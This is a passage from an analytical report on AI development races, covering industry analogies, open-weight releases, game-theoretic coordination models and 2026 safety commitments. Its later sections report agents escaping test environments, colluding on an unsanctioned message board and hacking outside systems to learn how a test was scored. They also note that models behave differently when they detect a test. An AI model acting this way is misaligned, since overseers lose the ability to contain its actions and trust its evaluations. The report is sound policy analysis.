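Most of the change came when a monopoly gained its first rival, and further rivals made little difference. Barahona and colleagues think the New York effect is so small because most garages there already had plenty of competition. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found almost no effect.

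This is the best evidence from outside AI on how many competitors it takes to cause harm. It supports the view, shared by Gan and Polborn, that one firm is more careful than two. It also suggests that going from three rivals to ten may matter less than going from one to two, at least when the harm comes from pleasing customers. Accidents are different because each additional developer could have one.

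### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

American nuclear power is a contrasting case. Utilities once owned all the country's reactors and sold electricity at prices regulators set to cover their costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Critics feared the new owners would spend less on safety.

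Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that stayed with regulated utilities. A nationwide trend, such as better equipment, should have affected both groups, so a difference that appeared after the sales is more likely to have resulted from them. Hausman looked at fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation, and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also ran more of the time, which might have been expected to cause more incidents.

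Hausman's explanation is that a reactor costs a lot to build and little to run, so each day of operation is very profitable. Suppose a reactor earns $500,000 a day after running costs, and a $1 million repair would cut the yearly chance of a 30-day shutdown from 20% to 10%. The repair would save $1.5 million a year on average, so an owner who keeps the profits will pay for it. A utility has less reason to pay for the repair if its regulator lets it charge customers enough to cover its costs anyway.

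The improvement in safety may not be real. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected what it describes as problems with data and method in this line of research, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used only data from before 2008. It is safer to conclude only that competition did not make these plants measurably more dangerous.

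*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) compared how reliably reactors ran in many countries and found that the effects of opening electricity markets varied widely. The clearest successes were in the United States and Canada. Reliability is not the same as safety, but Hausman's explanation depends on owners avoiding shutdowns, so it may not apply in countries where competition didn't lead them to do so.

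The study is also weak evidence for having many AI developers, because the sales increased competition by exposing owners to market prices but also concentrated the ownership of reactors.

### What separates the cases

Competition may have done harm in some of these cases and not in others because they differ in whether buyers can judge quality, whether poor work hurts the firm that does it, and whether a regulator inspects the work. The last row applies the same conditions to AI.

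| | Can buyers judge quality? | Does poor work cost the firm? | Does a regulator inspect? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, from published scores | Somewhat, but so does finishing second | No | Faster, lower quality |
| Emissions tests | Yes, but many drivers want a false pass | Only if the state catches it | Yes, with limited success | More false passes |
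| US nuclear plants | No | Yes, through lost sales | Yes, and it can shut a plant | No measurable harm |
| Frontier AI | Everyday faults, but not rare dangers | Partly | Only in part | Disputed |

Giving buyers good information protects less than one might expect. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure, but competition still lowered it because the credit went mainly to whoever finished first. Drivers know whether their car passed inspection, and a pass is what they are paying for. Electricity customers, by contrast, don't know how safe the reactor is. Published safety scores for AI models would therefore help only if customers cared enough about them to wait for a safer model.

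How much a failure hurts the firm fits the results better. Some failures do hurt AI developers. Customers leave if a coding agent deletes their files, and OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents broke into other companies. Developers are a little like reactor owners, since a model they have to withdraw earns nothing.

But stopping for repairs has different consequences in the two industries. A reactor that shuts for a month can sell its electricity at the market price as soon as it restarts. An AI developer that withdraws a model for a month may lose its customers to a rival for good. The reactor is also already built, so nobody gains by finishing it early. Fear of a shutdown gives a reactor's owner a reason to do maintenance, but an AI developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to release its next model before testing is complete. In this, AI developers are more like the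 scientists racing to publish.

Inspection clearly helps only when inspectors are hard to fool and independent of the firms they inspect. Hausman stresses that the American result depended on a strong regulator that could close unsafe plants, and might not hold under weaker rules. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors reviewed for longer before getting an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. A 10% longer review was associated with about 4% fewer events, and the relationship held after adjusting for many other differences between plants.

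New York State also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its garages in 2010, visiting every garage at least once, and revoked or suspended 175 licences. Garages with more rivals still passed more cars. Barahona and colleagues note that enforcement gets harder when all firms cheat in similar ways, because no firm's pass rate stands out. Tighter standards don't solve the problem either. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

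Frontier AI has nothing like the nuclear regulator. Laws in California and Europe mostly require developers to disclose what they do, and outside testers usually need a developer's invitation. These testers are in much the same position as the garages, because the company they test can choose someone else next time. A law that made every developer hire a private tester of its own choice could make this worse, since testers would compete for clients. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving one firm the right to inspect all the cars in an area, or assigning each driver to a station and charging those who want to switch. A government could likewise assign testers to AI developers.

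Even an honest tester can be fooled. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it behaved. The article also describes research that found carmakers cheated more on emissions when competition was fiercer. Some AI models also behave better when they notice a test, even if nobody designed them to, so an AI developer could pass a test it should have failed without intending to cheat.

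### When outsiders bear the harm

The comparison with other industries is least reliable for dangers that fall mainly on people who are neither customers nor owners. There is a hint of this problem in Chile, where the new competitors made inspection firms more lenient about both smog and mechanical safety, by about 5 percentage points each. Pollution rose, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. One possible reason is that drivers learn about bad brakes from the inspection even if the car passes, and then repair them or drive more carefully because they would be hurt in a crash. They have no such reason to fix a dirty exhaust. But accidents have many causes, so a small increase would be hard to detect.

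Much of the danger from AI is like car exhaust, because the victims of misuse are seldom the developer's customers. Competition for customers may increase this kind of harm, and the Chilean study shows how much it can weaken a safeguard. Barahona and colleagues estimate that competition among inspection firms makes vehicle emissions in Santiago 31% higher than they would be with a single firm. Abolishing the smog checks would make emissions 56% higher, so competition removes more than half of the checks' benefit.

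The nuclear study is not much reassurance about catastrophes either. Hausman could count fires and malfunctions but not measure the risk of a meltdown, and had to assume that the two rise and fall together. An owner who wants to avoid shutdowns will prevent the faults that cause them, but those may not be the faults that lead to a disaster. The law also limits what owners have to pay after a catastrophic accident, so they would bear only part of the losses. Researchers can at least study decades of minor incidents at reactors that change slowly. AI developers replace their models within months, and small failures in one model may be a poor guide to the worst that the next could do.

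## Whether releasing models openly eases or worsens the race

In most of the models and cases so far, whoever finished first won something the others could not share. But a developer that publishes its methods or its model's weights gives rivals part of what it has gained, so openness affects how much there is to win, however many developers there are. Gan concludes that complete openness would end the race between AI developers, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to make the race closer and more dangerous.

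### If every lab published at once

Gan supposes that every lab immediately publishes what it learns about making models more capable. All the labs then work from the same knowledge and reach each new level of capability together. Their speed depends on the average amount of research they do.

Under these conditions, a lab that does more research brings every lab's arrival forward equally. With three labs, each therefore has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership, however much it spends.

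Sharing findings also removes the externality. A lab that speeds up by a month when findings are private gets the whole benefit of arriving a month sooner, but adds only a third of the hazard that all three labs would add by speeding up together. If findings are shared, the same extra research brings the common arrival forward by only a third of a month. The lab's benefit also falls to a third, so its ratio of benefit to hazard is the same as under a common rule.

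For example, suppose that the cumulative hazard would rise by 0.6% if all three labs arrived a month sooner. With Gan's values for the prize and the cost of waiting, a lab would face these choices, with gains and losses given as shares of what it can expect to receive:

| | Gain from speeding up | Loss from added hazard | Does it speed up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings, prize depends on speed | 2.75% | 0.2% | Yes |
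| Private findings, prize does not depend on speed | 0.25% | 0.2% | Yes |
| All findings published at once | 0.083% | 0.2% | No |
| Common rule, all three labs move together | 0.25% | 0.6% | No |

In each of the last two rows, the loss is 2.4 times the gain. Labs that publish everything therefore settle at the pace a common rule would set. In Gan's main case, ending only the contest would leave labs spending 0.33% of their compute on capability research, while full publication would reduce this to 0.06%.

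Schumpeter worried that immediate copying would discourage research in this way. Gan welcomes the resulting slowdown because it gives safety research more time, but it is a drawback for anyone who mainly wants discoveries sooner.

Gan also assumes that three labs pooling their findings advance no faster than one lab doing the same share of research alone. In practice, sharing avoids a lot of duplicated work. This would not change the result under full publication, since the labs would do less research to reach the same pace. But if labs shared only some findings and still competed for the prize, less duplication could make the race faster.

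### What real releases leave out

Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal. One is delay, because a lab keeps its head start until it publishes. With Gan's numbers, a three-month lead over two otherwise equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to about 39%, so labs again have some reason to race.

Labs also keep some research private. A lab could read everyone else's findings and withhold one of its own that puts it ahead. Publishing weights does not prevent this, because a rival that downloads a model gets the model's abilities without a full account of how to build a better one.

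Gan's calculation also leaves out the effect of published findings reaching foreign rivals. If American labs shared findings only with one another, they would need some way to keep foreign developers out. At present, weights mostly travel from foreign developers to American labs. Moonshot publishes its best model's weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs closed. The two leaders can study Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in detail, but this does nothing to stop them racing each other. Gan's result is therefore useful for showing what openness would have to achieve, but today's open-weight releases fall far short of it.

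### Why Bostrom expected a closer race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) separately considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought the short-term effects were mostly good, and that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in the long term too. He was mainly concerned that sharing code and science could intensify competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down.

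The race model Bostrom wrote with Armstrong and Shulman illustrates the concern. If enmity is full and everyone knows each team's capabilities, cutting the leader's lead from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 70% to 90%.

Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly because they assume different amounts of sharing. Gan assumes that labs publish everything, so none can turn shared knowledge into a private lead. Bostrom's concern applies when openness narrows the gap between developers but one can still win by adding something of its own. A little more openness could therefore make the race worse, even if complete openness would end it.

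The two models also differ on how much a small lead matters. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with even the smallest lead wins everything, so close competitors are under strong pressure to get ahead. In Gan's model, a one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by only about 1.08. Labs in Gan's model also choose only their speed, whereas teams in the older model give up safety directly.

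Bostrom's assumption about sharing fits the current race better, since developers publish some findings and withhold others. The consequences he feared are less certain, because customers can switch models and a small lead may not last. Bostrom also thought that whether openness is good in the long term might depend on whose welfare counts. People alive now could miss the benefits of AI if it arrives late, but a short delay matters much less to someone who gives equal weight to all future generations.

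### How far behind open models are

The gap between open and closed models determines how soon rivals and users can get a free substitute for the best closed model. Raschka measures it as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Two earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, were 71 and 130 days behind at release.

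Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI averages the gap since January 2026 on its own index of general capability, and Mozilla compares the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Barry found in October that the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

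| Source | Type of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

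The private benchmarks suggest that the shorter estimates understate how far behind open models are, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. All these figures also exclude unreleased models, so the real gap is longer if Anthropic or OpenAI has a much better model in private use.

### What fast followers do to the prize

The sooner open models catch up, the less time a leading developer has to charge extra for being ahead. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a fear that cheap, capable open models will turn AI into a commodity and cut the leaders' profit margins. In September, by Mozilla's count, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on the Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much.

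In Gan's model, cutting the prize from 50% to 25% of what labs stand to gain would slow the race considerably. The share of compute that labs devote to capability research would fall from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

But open releases may not have reduced the reward for leading by much. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so many people still pay for them. Mozilla estimates that when open models lag by 4.4 months, closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. In its comparison, both kinds of model can handle tasks of under eight hours, so a leader mostly keeps the customers with longer tasks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rapidly growing spending on compute also suggests that they still expect a large reward for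 leading.

Even if fast followers reduce the reward for developing a new model, they can make a developer more eager to release one it has already trained. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month from its current model and would earn $120 million from the next. An extra month of testing costs it $20 million in lost income. If an open model matches the current one and cuts the developer's income to $30 million, the same month of testing costs $90 million. This is Arrow's replacement effect in reverse, since a company gives up little by replacing a product that no longer earns much.

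How much a leading developer loses by delaying a release also depends on how followers catch up. If they learn a lot from the leader's released model, for instance by training on its answers, a later release delays them too. If they would catch up on the same date anyway, each month of testing reduces the leader's advantage. Fast followers therefore probably reduce what developers will spend to get far ahead, but increase the pressure to release finished models quickly. There is little evidence on which effect is larger.

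Open weights can also bring more competitors close to the frontier. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company built K3.1 Pro from an earlier model, Kimi K3, by spending much more computing power on the later stages of training. Kimi K3's weights were already public, so another company with enough chips and skill could have tried the same thing without paying to train a model from scratch. That is good for innovation, but in most models of AI races, an additional competitor increases the danger.

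### Safeguards that users can remove

Open weights carry some dangers unrelated to racing. A developer that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block suspicious requests and ban users. None of this works on a downloaded copy, which a user can also retrain until it stops refusing harmful requests. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore has to prevent misuse by limiting the model's capabilities before release.

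Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training. Constantin (2026) reported the change in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, before the weights came out. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the earlier Kimi K3 had scored only 33%, so removing the material cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. The effect was probably small because finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as writing and repairing software, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well.

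British tests in December confirmed that a lot of hacking ability remained. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests in which the two models attacked simulated company networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and restricts access so that it can block dangerous requests. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the full attack on one network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. That is too few attempts to show that either model is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

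The simulated networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that Kimi could break into a well-protected company. Still, they show how quickly open models are improving. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test in July, compared with an average of 76.2% for the best American models.

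Criminals already use open models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. Keeping all weights closed would therefore block only one of the ways attackers get models. The agency also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so ordinary security measures still help a great deal.

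Open models may make it more important to apply those measures quickly. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on the unfixed versions for roughly $1,000 per attack. In October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether he had misjudged the danger.

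Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available to everyone. The AI Security Institute estimated in July that this lag was four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Delaying open release therefore helps against misuse, although in Gan's model it also brings back part of the race.

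An open release can also make other developers less careful. A capable open-weight model that refuses no requests could give OpenAI grounds to relax its own safeguards under its clause about careless rivals.

### Research and independence

Outside testers with enough computing power can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission. They can examine the numbers inside the model as it works, retrain it and see how its behaviour changes, or repeat another group's experiment on exactly the same model. El and Zou's study of honesty, for example, depended on retraining open-weight models. But experiments on open models may not reveal problems that exist only in the most capable closed ones.

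Publishing a model also protects its users from orders like the US directive on Anthropic's models, because no government or company can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. For the same reason, a dangerous model cannot be recalled. This protection matters most to people whom commercial suppliers neglect. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities they came from, and farmers in East Africa who use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal.

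The largest open models give users less independence. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, which is roughly the capacity of 19 H100 chips. Most users would have to rent the hardware, although they could choose among companies offering the same model. The expense also keeps some attackers from running a private copy, but $42 for a successful attack is not much of an obstacle.

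Many benefits of open release do not require the newest weights. A speech model for a small language can build on last year's technology, and El and Zou needed only small models for their experiments. Attackers gain more from the latest abilities because defenders have had less time to prepare for them. Holding back the most capable weights for several months would therefore preserve much of the benefit while reducing the harm. But a developer that waited alone would lose users to any rival that released its weights immediately.

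## Whether rivals can slow down together

A developer that slows down alone falls behind, but if its rivals slow down equally, they all keep their places. Many companies could then keep trying different ideas while taking more time to test the results, so society would not have to choose between a dangerous race and a single dominant developer. The arrangement could last only if each developer preferred it to a race, trusted its rivals to keep to it and could find out if they didn't.

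### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing no matter what the other does. A counterargument from August 2026 is that this is true only when the risk of catastrophe is low. When the risk is high, each side would rather hold back than win, as long as the other also holds back.

An invented example shows the difference. Two sides, A and B, each decide whether to build a very powerful AI. The winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100, but a catastrophe costs each of them 900. If both build, they are equally likely to win. These are A's expected payoffs:

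| | 5% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither builds** | 0 | 0 |
| **Only A builds** | 50 | −100 |
| **Only B builds** | −140 | −260 |
| **Both build** | −45 | −180 |

For instance, if only A builds and the risk is 5%, A gets 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50.

With a 5% risk, A does better by building whether or not B builds, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% risk, A should still build if B does, because −180 is better than −260. But if B holds back, A does best by holding back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. There are two equilibria, one where both sides build and one where neither does, and both sides prefer the second.

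The game changes from one kind to the other when the risk reaches 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%. That threshold would be 1% if a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it were only as bad as winning is good.

How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because neither side loses if nobody builds, but it does affect how much the two sides need to trust each other. With a 20% risk, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that B will. If losing were five times as bad, A would need to be at least 71% sure.

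The argument is sound, but it applies only to people who believe the risk is high and who take most of the harm into account. A company that considers only its future profits may think a catastrophe is not much worse for it than losing the race. Developers also disagree about the risk. One that puts it at 5% will build regardless of what the others do, and its rivals will then build too, even if they put it at 20%. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is this confident.

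### How far two rivals would go

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem in a race over time. Two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits grow as its own technology improves and shrink as its rival's improves. The hazard depends on the more advanced technology, so it disappears only when both firms have stopped. A catastrophe wipes out both firms' future profits.

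If another year of progress would raise a firm's profits by 80% and the hazard is 50% a year, the firm gains by continuing. It continues whatever its rival does if the hazard is low enough. When the hazard is high, the firm would like to stop, but only if its rival stops too, because stopping alone would leave it facing the same danger with a worse product.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a ceiling, the point where a firm level with its rival would stop even if it expected the rival to make no more progress. Continuing is most worthwhile when the rival stands still, so if it isn't worth the danger then, it never is. A firm that stops at the ceiling also knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

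The same reasoning works for more than two firms. In this model, many developers can still stop, as long as they can all see what the others are doing.

But a ceiling doesn't make the race safe. If the units of time in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples are years, the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year. Both firms stop after about 3.5 years, when the hazard has reached 80% a year. By then, there is a 78% chance that a catastrophe has happened. A monopolist with the same technology would stop after 1.9 years, with a 44% chance of catastrophe by that point.

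The two firms would both be better off if they agreed to stop before the ceiling, because near it much of what each gains from progress comes at the other's expense. The public would probably want them to stop even earlier, since the firms count only their own profits.

### When a stop is hard to see

Firms may not notice immediately that a rival has stopped. Until they do, the firm that stopped loses customers while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms take long enough to notice, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and a catastrophe is then certain to happen eventually.

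In another of their examples, progress raises a firm's own profits at a continuous rate of 50% a year (about 65% over a full year) and cuts its rival's profits at a continuous rate of 25% a year (about 22% over a full year). The hazard is 100% a year, so a catastrophe would happen after one year on average. Firms discount future money at 10% a year. Endless racing is then an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. The threshold is so long because the race is so dangerous that a firm would take almost any chance of ending it.

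With a hazard of 60% a year, the limit falls to seven years. If the hazard is below 50%, each firm gains more from progress than it risks, so it races even if it can see everything its rival does. More dangerous technology therefore makes cooperation easier in this model, provided the firms recognise the danger.

Faster news rules out endless racing, but each firm still prefers to stop second, because it earns a little more by continuing until it hears that its rival has stopped. The firms overshoot the ceiling while each waits for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is fast, the average overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay in the news.

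### Doubts about the rival

A firm may also fear that its rival is reckless and will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh use "perceived rationality" to mean the probability each firm assigns to the other not being reckless, and find that the outcome depends on whether this probability is low, medium or high.

When trust is low, no firm ever stops. When trust is medium, two reasonable firms can stop together on an agreed date, but an endless race is also an equilibrium because neither will stop first. When trust is high, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is too likely to keep racing, since a reasonable rival will also stop once it learns that the firm has stopped.

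With a hazard of 100% a year and the other values from the example above, their formulas give these boundaries:

| Average time to notice a stop | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Below 7% | 7–30% | Above 30% |
| 2 years | Below 9% | 9–17% | Above 17% |
| 15 months | Below 11% | 11–13% | Above 13% |

If each firm takes two years to notice that the other has stopped, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is reasonable, two reasonable firms will race forever at most 4% of the time. They need so little trust because the race in this example is almost certain to destroy the industry, and they would need more if the hazard were lower.

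When firms can learn sooner whether a rival has stopped, a firm needs less trust to stop first, but both need more trust to stop on an agreed date. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has kept the agreement loses little by racing until then, but if both firms do this, neither stops. At a trust level of about 8%, the firms can stop on an agreed date if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is an endless race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if the news takes less than seven months.

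AI developers can see each other's released models but not the research inside each company, so they would need outside inspectors to tell whether a rival had slowed down. Monitoring alone would not be enough, because they would also need some reason to expect the rival to cooperate.

Most proposals would slow AI development rather than stop it for good, and a company could secretly speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh leave the possibility of restarting to future work. Their results may therefore make cooperation look easier than it would be.

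### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan estimates how much safer one cautious lab could make the industry. In the main calculation, three racing labs each spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three labs followed the rule, it would fall to 6%. One lab's restraint achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

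Smaller cuts do not work much better:

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow down a little because each now has about a one-in-two chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership, up from one in three, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. Each now accepts a month's delay if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least about 7.5%, down from 8.3%.

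With Gan's numbers, a cautious lab that cut its research to 0.06% would reduce its chance of winning from 33% to about 1%. It would be more likely to survive, but its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth. A voluntary pledge by all three labs would have a similar weakness, because each could gain by breaking it.

Rivals may respond to restraint by speeding up. When one of three equal labs in a race slows down slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has without it. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. Gan's main case is exactly on this boundary, so slightly different numbers could lead the other two labs either to slow down or to speed up.

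The model leaves out the influence of a good example, which is central to Amodei's idea of a race to the top. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access to outside evaluators, so one company acting alone can sometimes change what its rivals do. But a company sacrifices much less by making that promise than by giving up its place in the race.

### What developers promised in 2026

Executives have said they would prefer to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to reach an enforceable agreement. One would expect these answers from players in a stag hunt, but executives can also easily say they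 support a pause when nobody expects it to happen.

In July, employees of the leading companies made a more concrete request in their "Pacing the Frontier" petition, asking the US government to back an international framework. Events later that summer gave their concerns more force.

The most important incident was the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the cybersecurity test they were taking, not to steal the answers.

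In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective". Nobody was hurt in the incident, and the economic damage was small. But Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and we can't tell from the incident how likely it is.

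Companies other than OpenAI have had similar, less severe incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident in which a model got out of a test environment.

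It is less clear that racing caused the incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that The New York Times found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That fits the theory that competitive pressure makes developers careless, but executives at companies without rivals also ignore warnings.

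Amodei's second reason for slowing down was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers now. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would be much more useful, because researchers can study how current models go wrong.

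His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

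Only the first was a commitment, and Anthropic made it only for itself. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, if evaluators were allowed to tell the other companies that a rival had slowed down or sped up, those companies could notice sooner.

Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators did not address the speed of development. On 29 September he also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay would not necessarily leave it with less money for the race.

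Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and pace the development of frontier models more generally. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI, which he considered infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and Amodei described its other voluntary actions as first steps he hoped to formalise.

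The promises so far are much narrower than the proposals:

| Event in 2026 | Commitments | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Davos remarks, January | None | A pause if every competitor pauses |
| Staff petition, July | None | An international framework for slowing development |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | Common limits on speed, first among democracies and then worldwide |
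| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies will adopt safety controls and audits | The same measures might later become law |
| Amodei's essay, 30 November | Anthropic has taken voluntary first steps | Laws on safety checks and the speed of development |

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing yet to a joint commitment. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

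Mascellino describes the four layers of checks that the companies accepted. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor should check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

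The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu reports. Neither Amazon nor any Chinese developer signed it.

Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and a lab that gets ahead of its rivals would gain as much as before. Audits could still make development safer if they led labs to do more safety work. In Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the racing labs would put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also had to follow a common rule on speed, the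 chance would fall to 4%.

This calculation probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up, because it assumes they reserve no computing power for customers, whose revenue they need to pay for their chips. Gan also doesn't measure how well the audits would work. An auditor who found a dangerous fault might persuade a board to delay a model, even though the accord sets no speed limit.

The regular meetings may matter more in the long run than the audits. They give rivals a place to discuss common standards, and perhaps eventually a common pace. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.

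### Competition law and protected incumbents

Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing on prices or output, because customers would pay more and get less. An agreement to delay better AI models could harm customers in a similar way. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. In business, a moat is anything that protects a successful company from newcomers. The administration objects that an agreement to stop competing would benefit the companies already in the lead.

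If all developers slow down equally, the leaders stay ahead. They could also spend less on research and more on serving customers, while users wait longer for better models. A broad antitrust exemption might protect agreements that had little to do with safety, and outsiders would have trouble telling them apart from real safety agreements.

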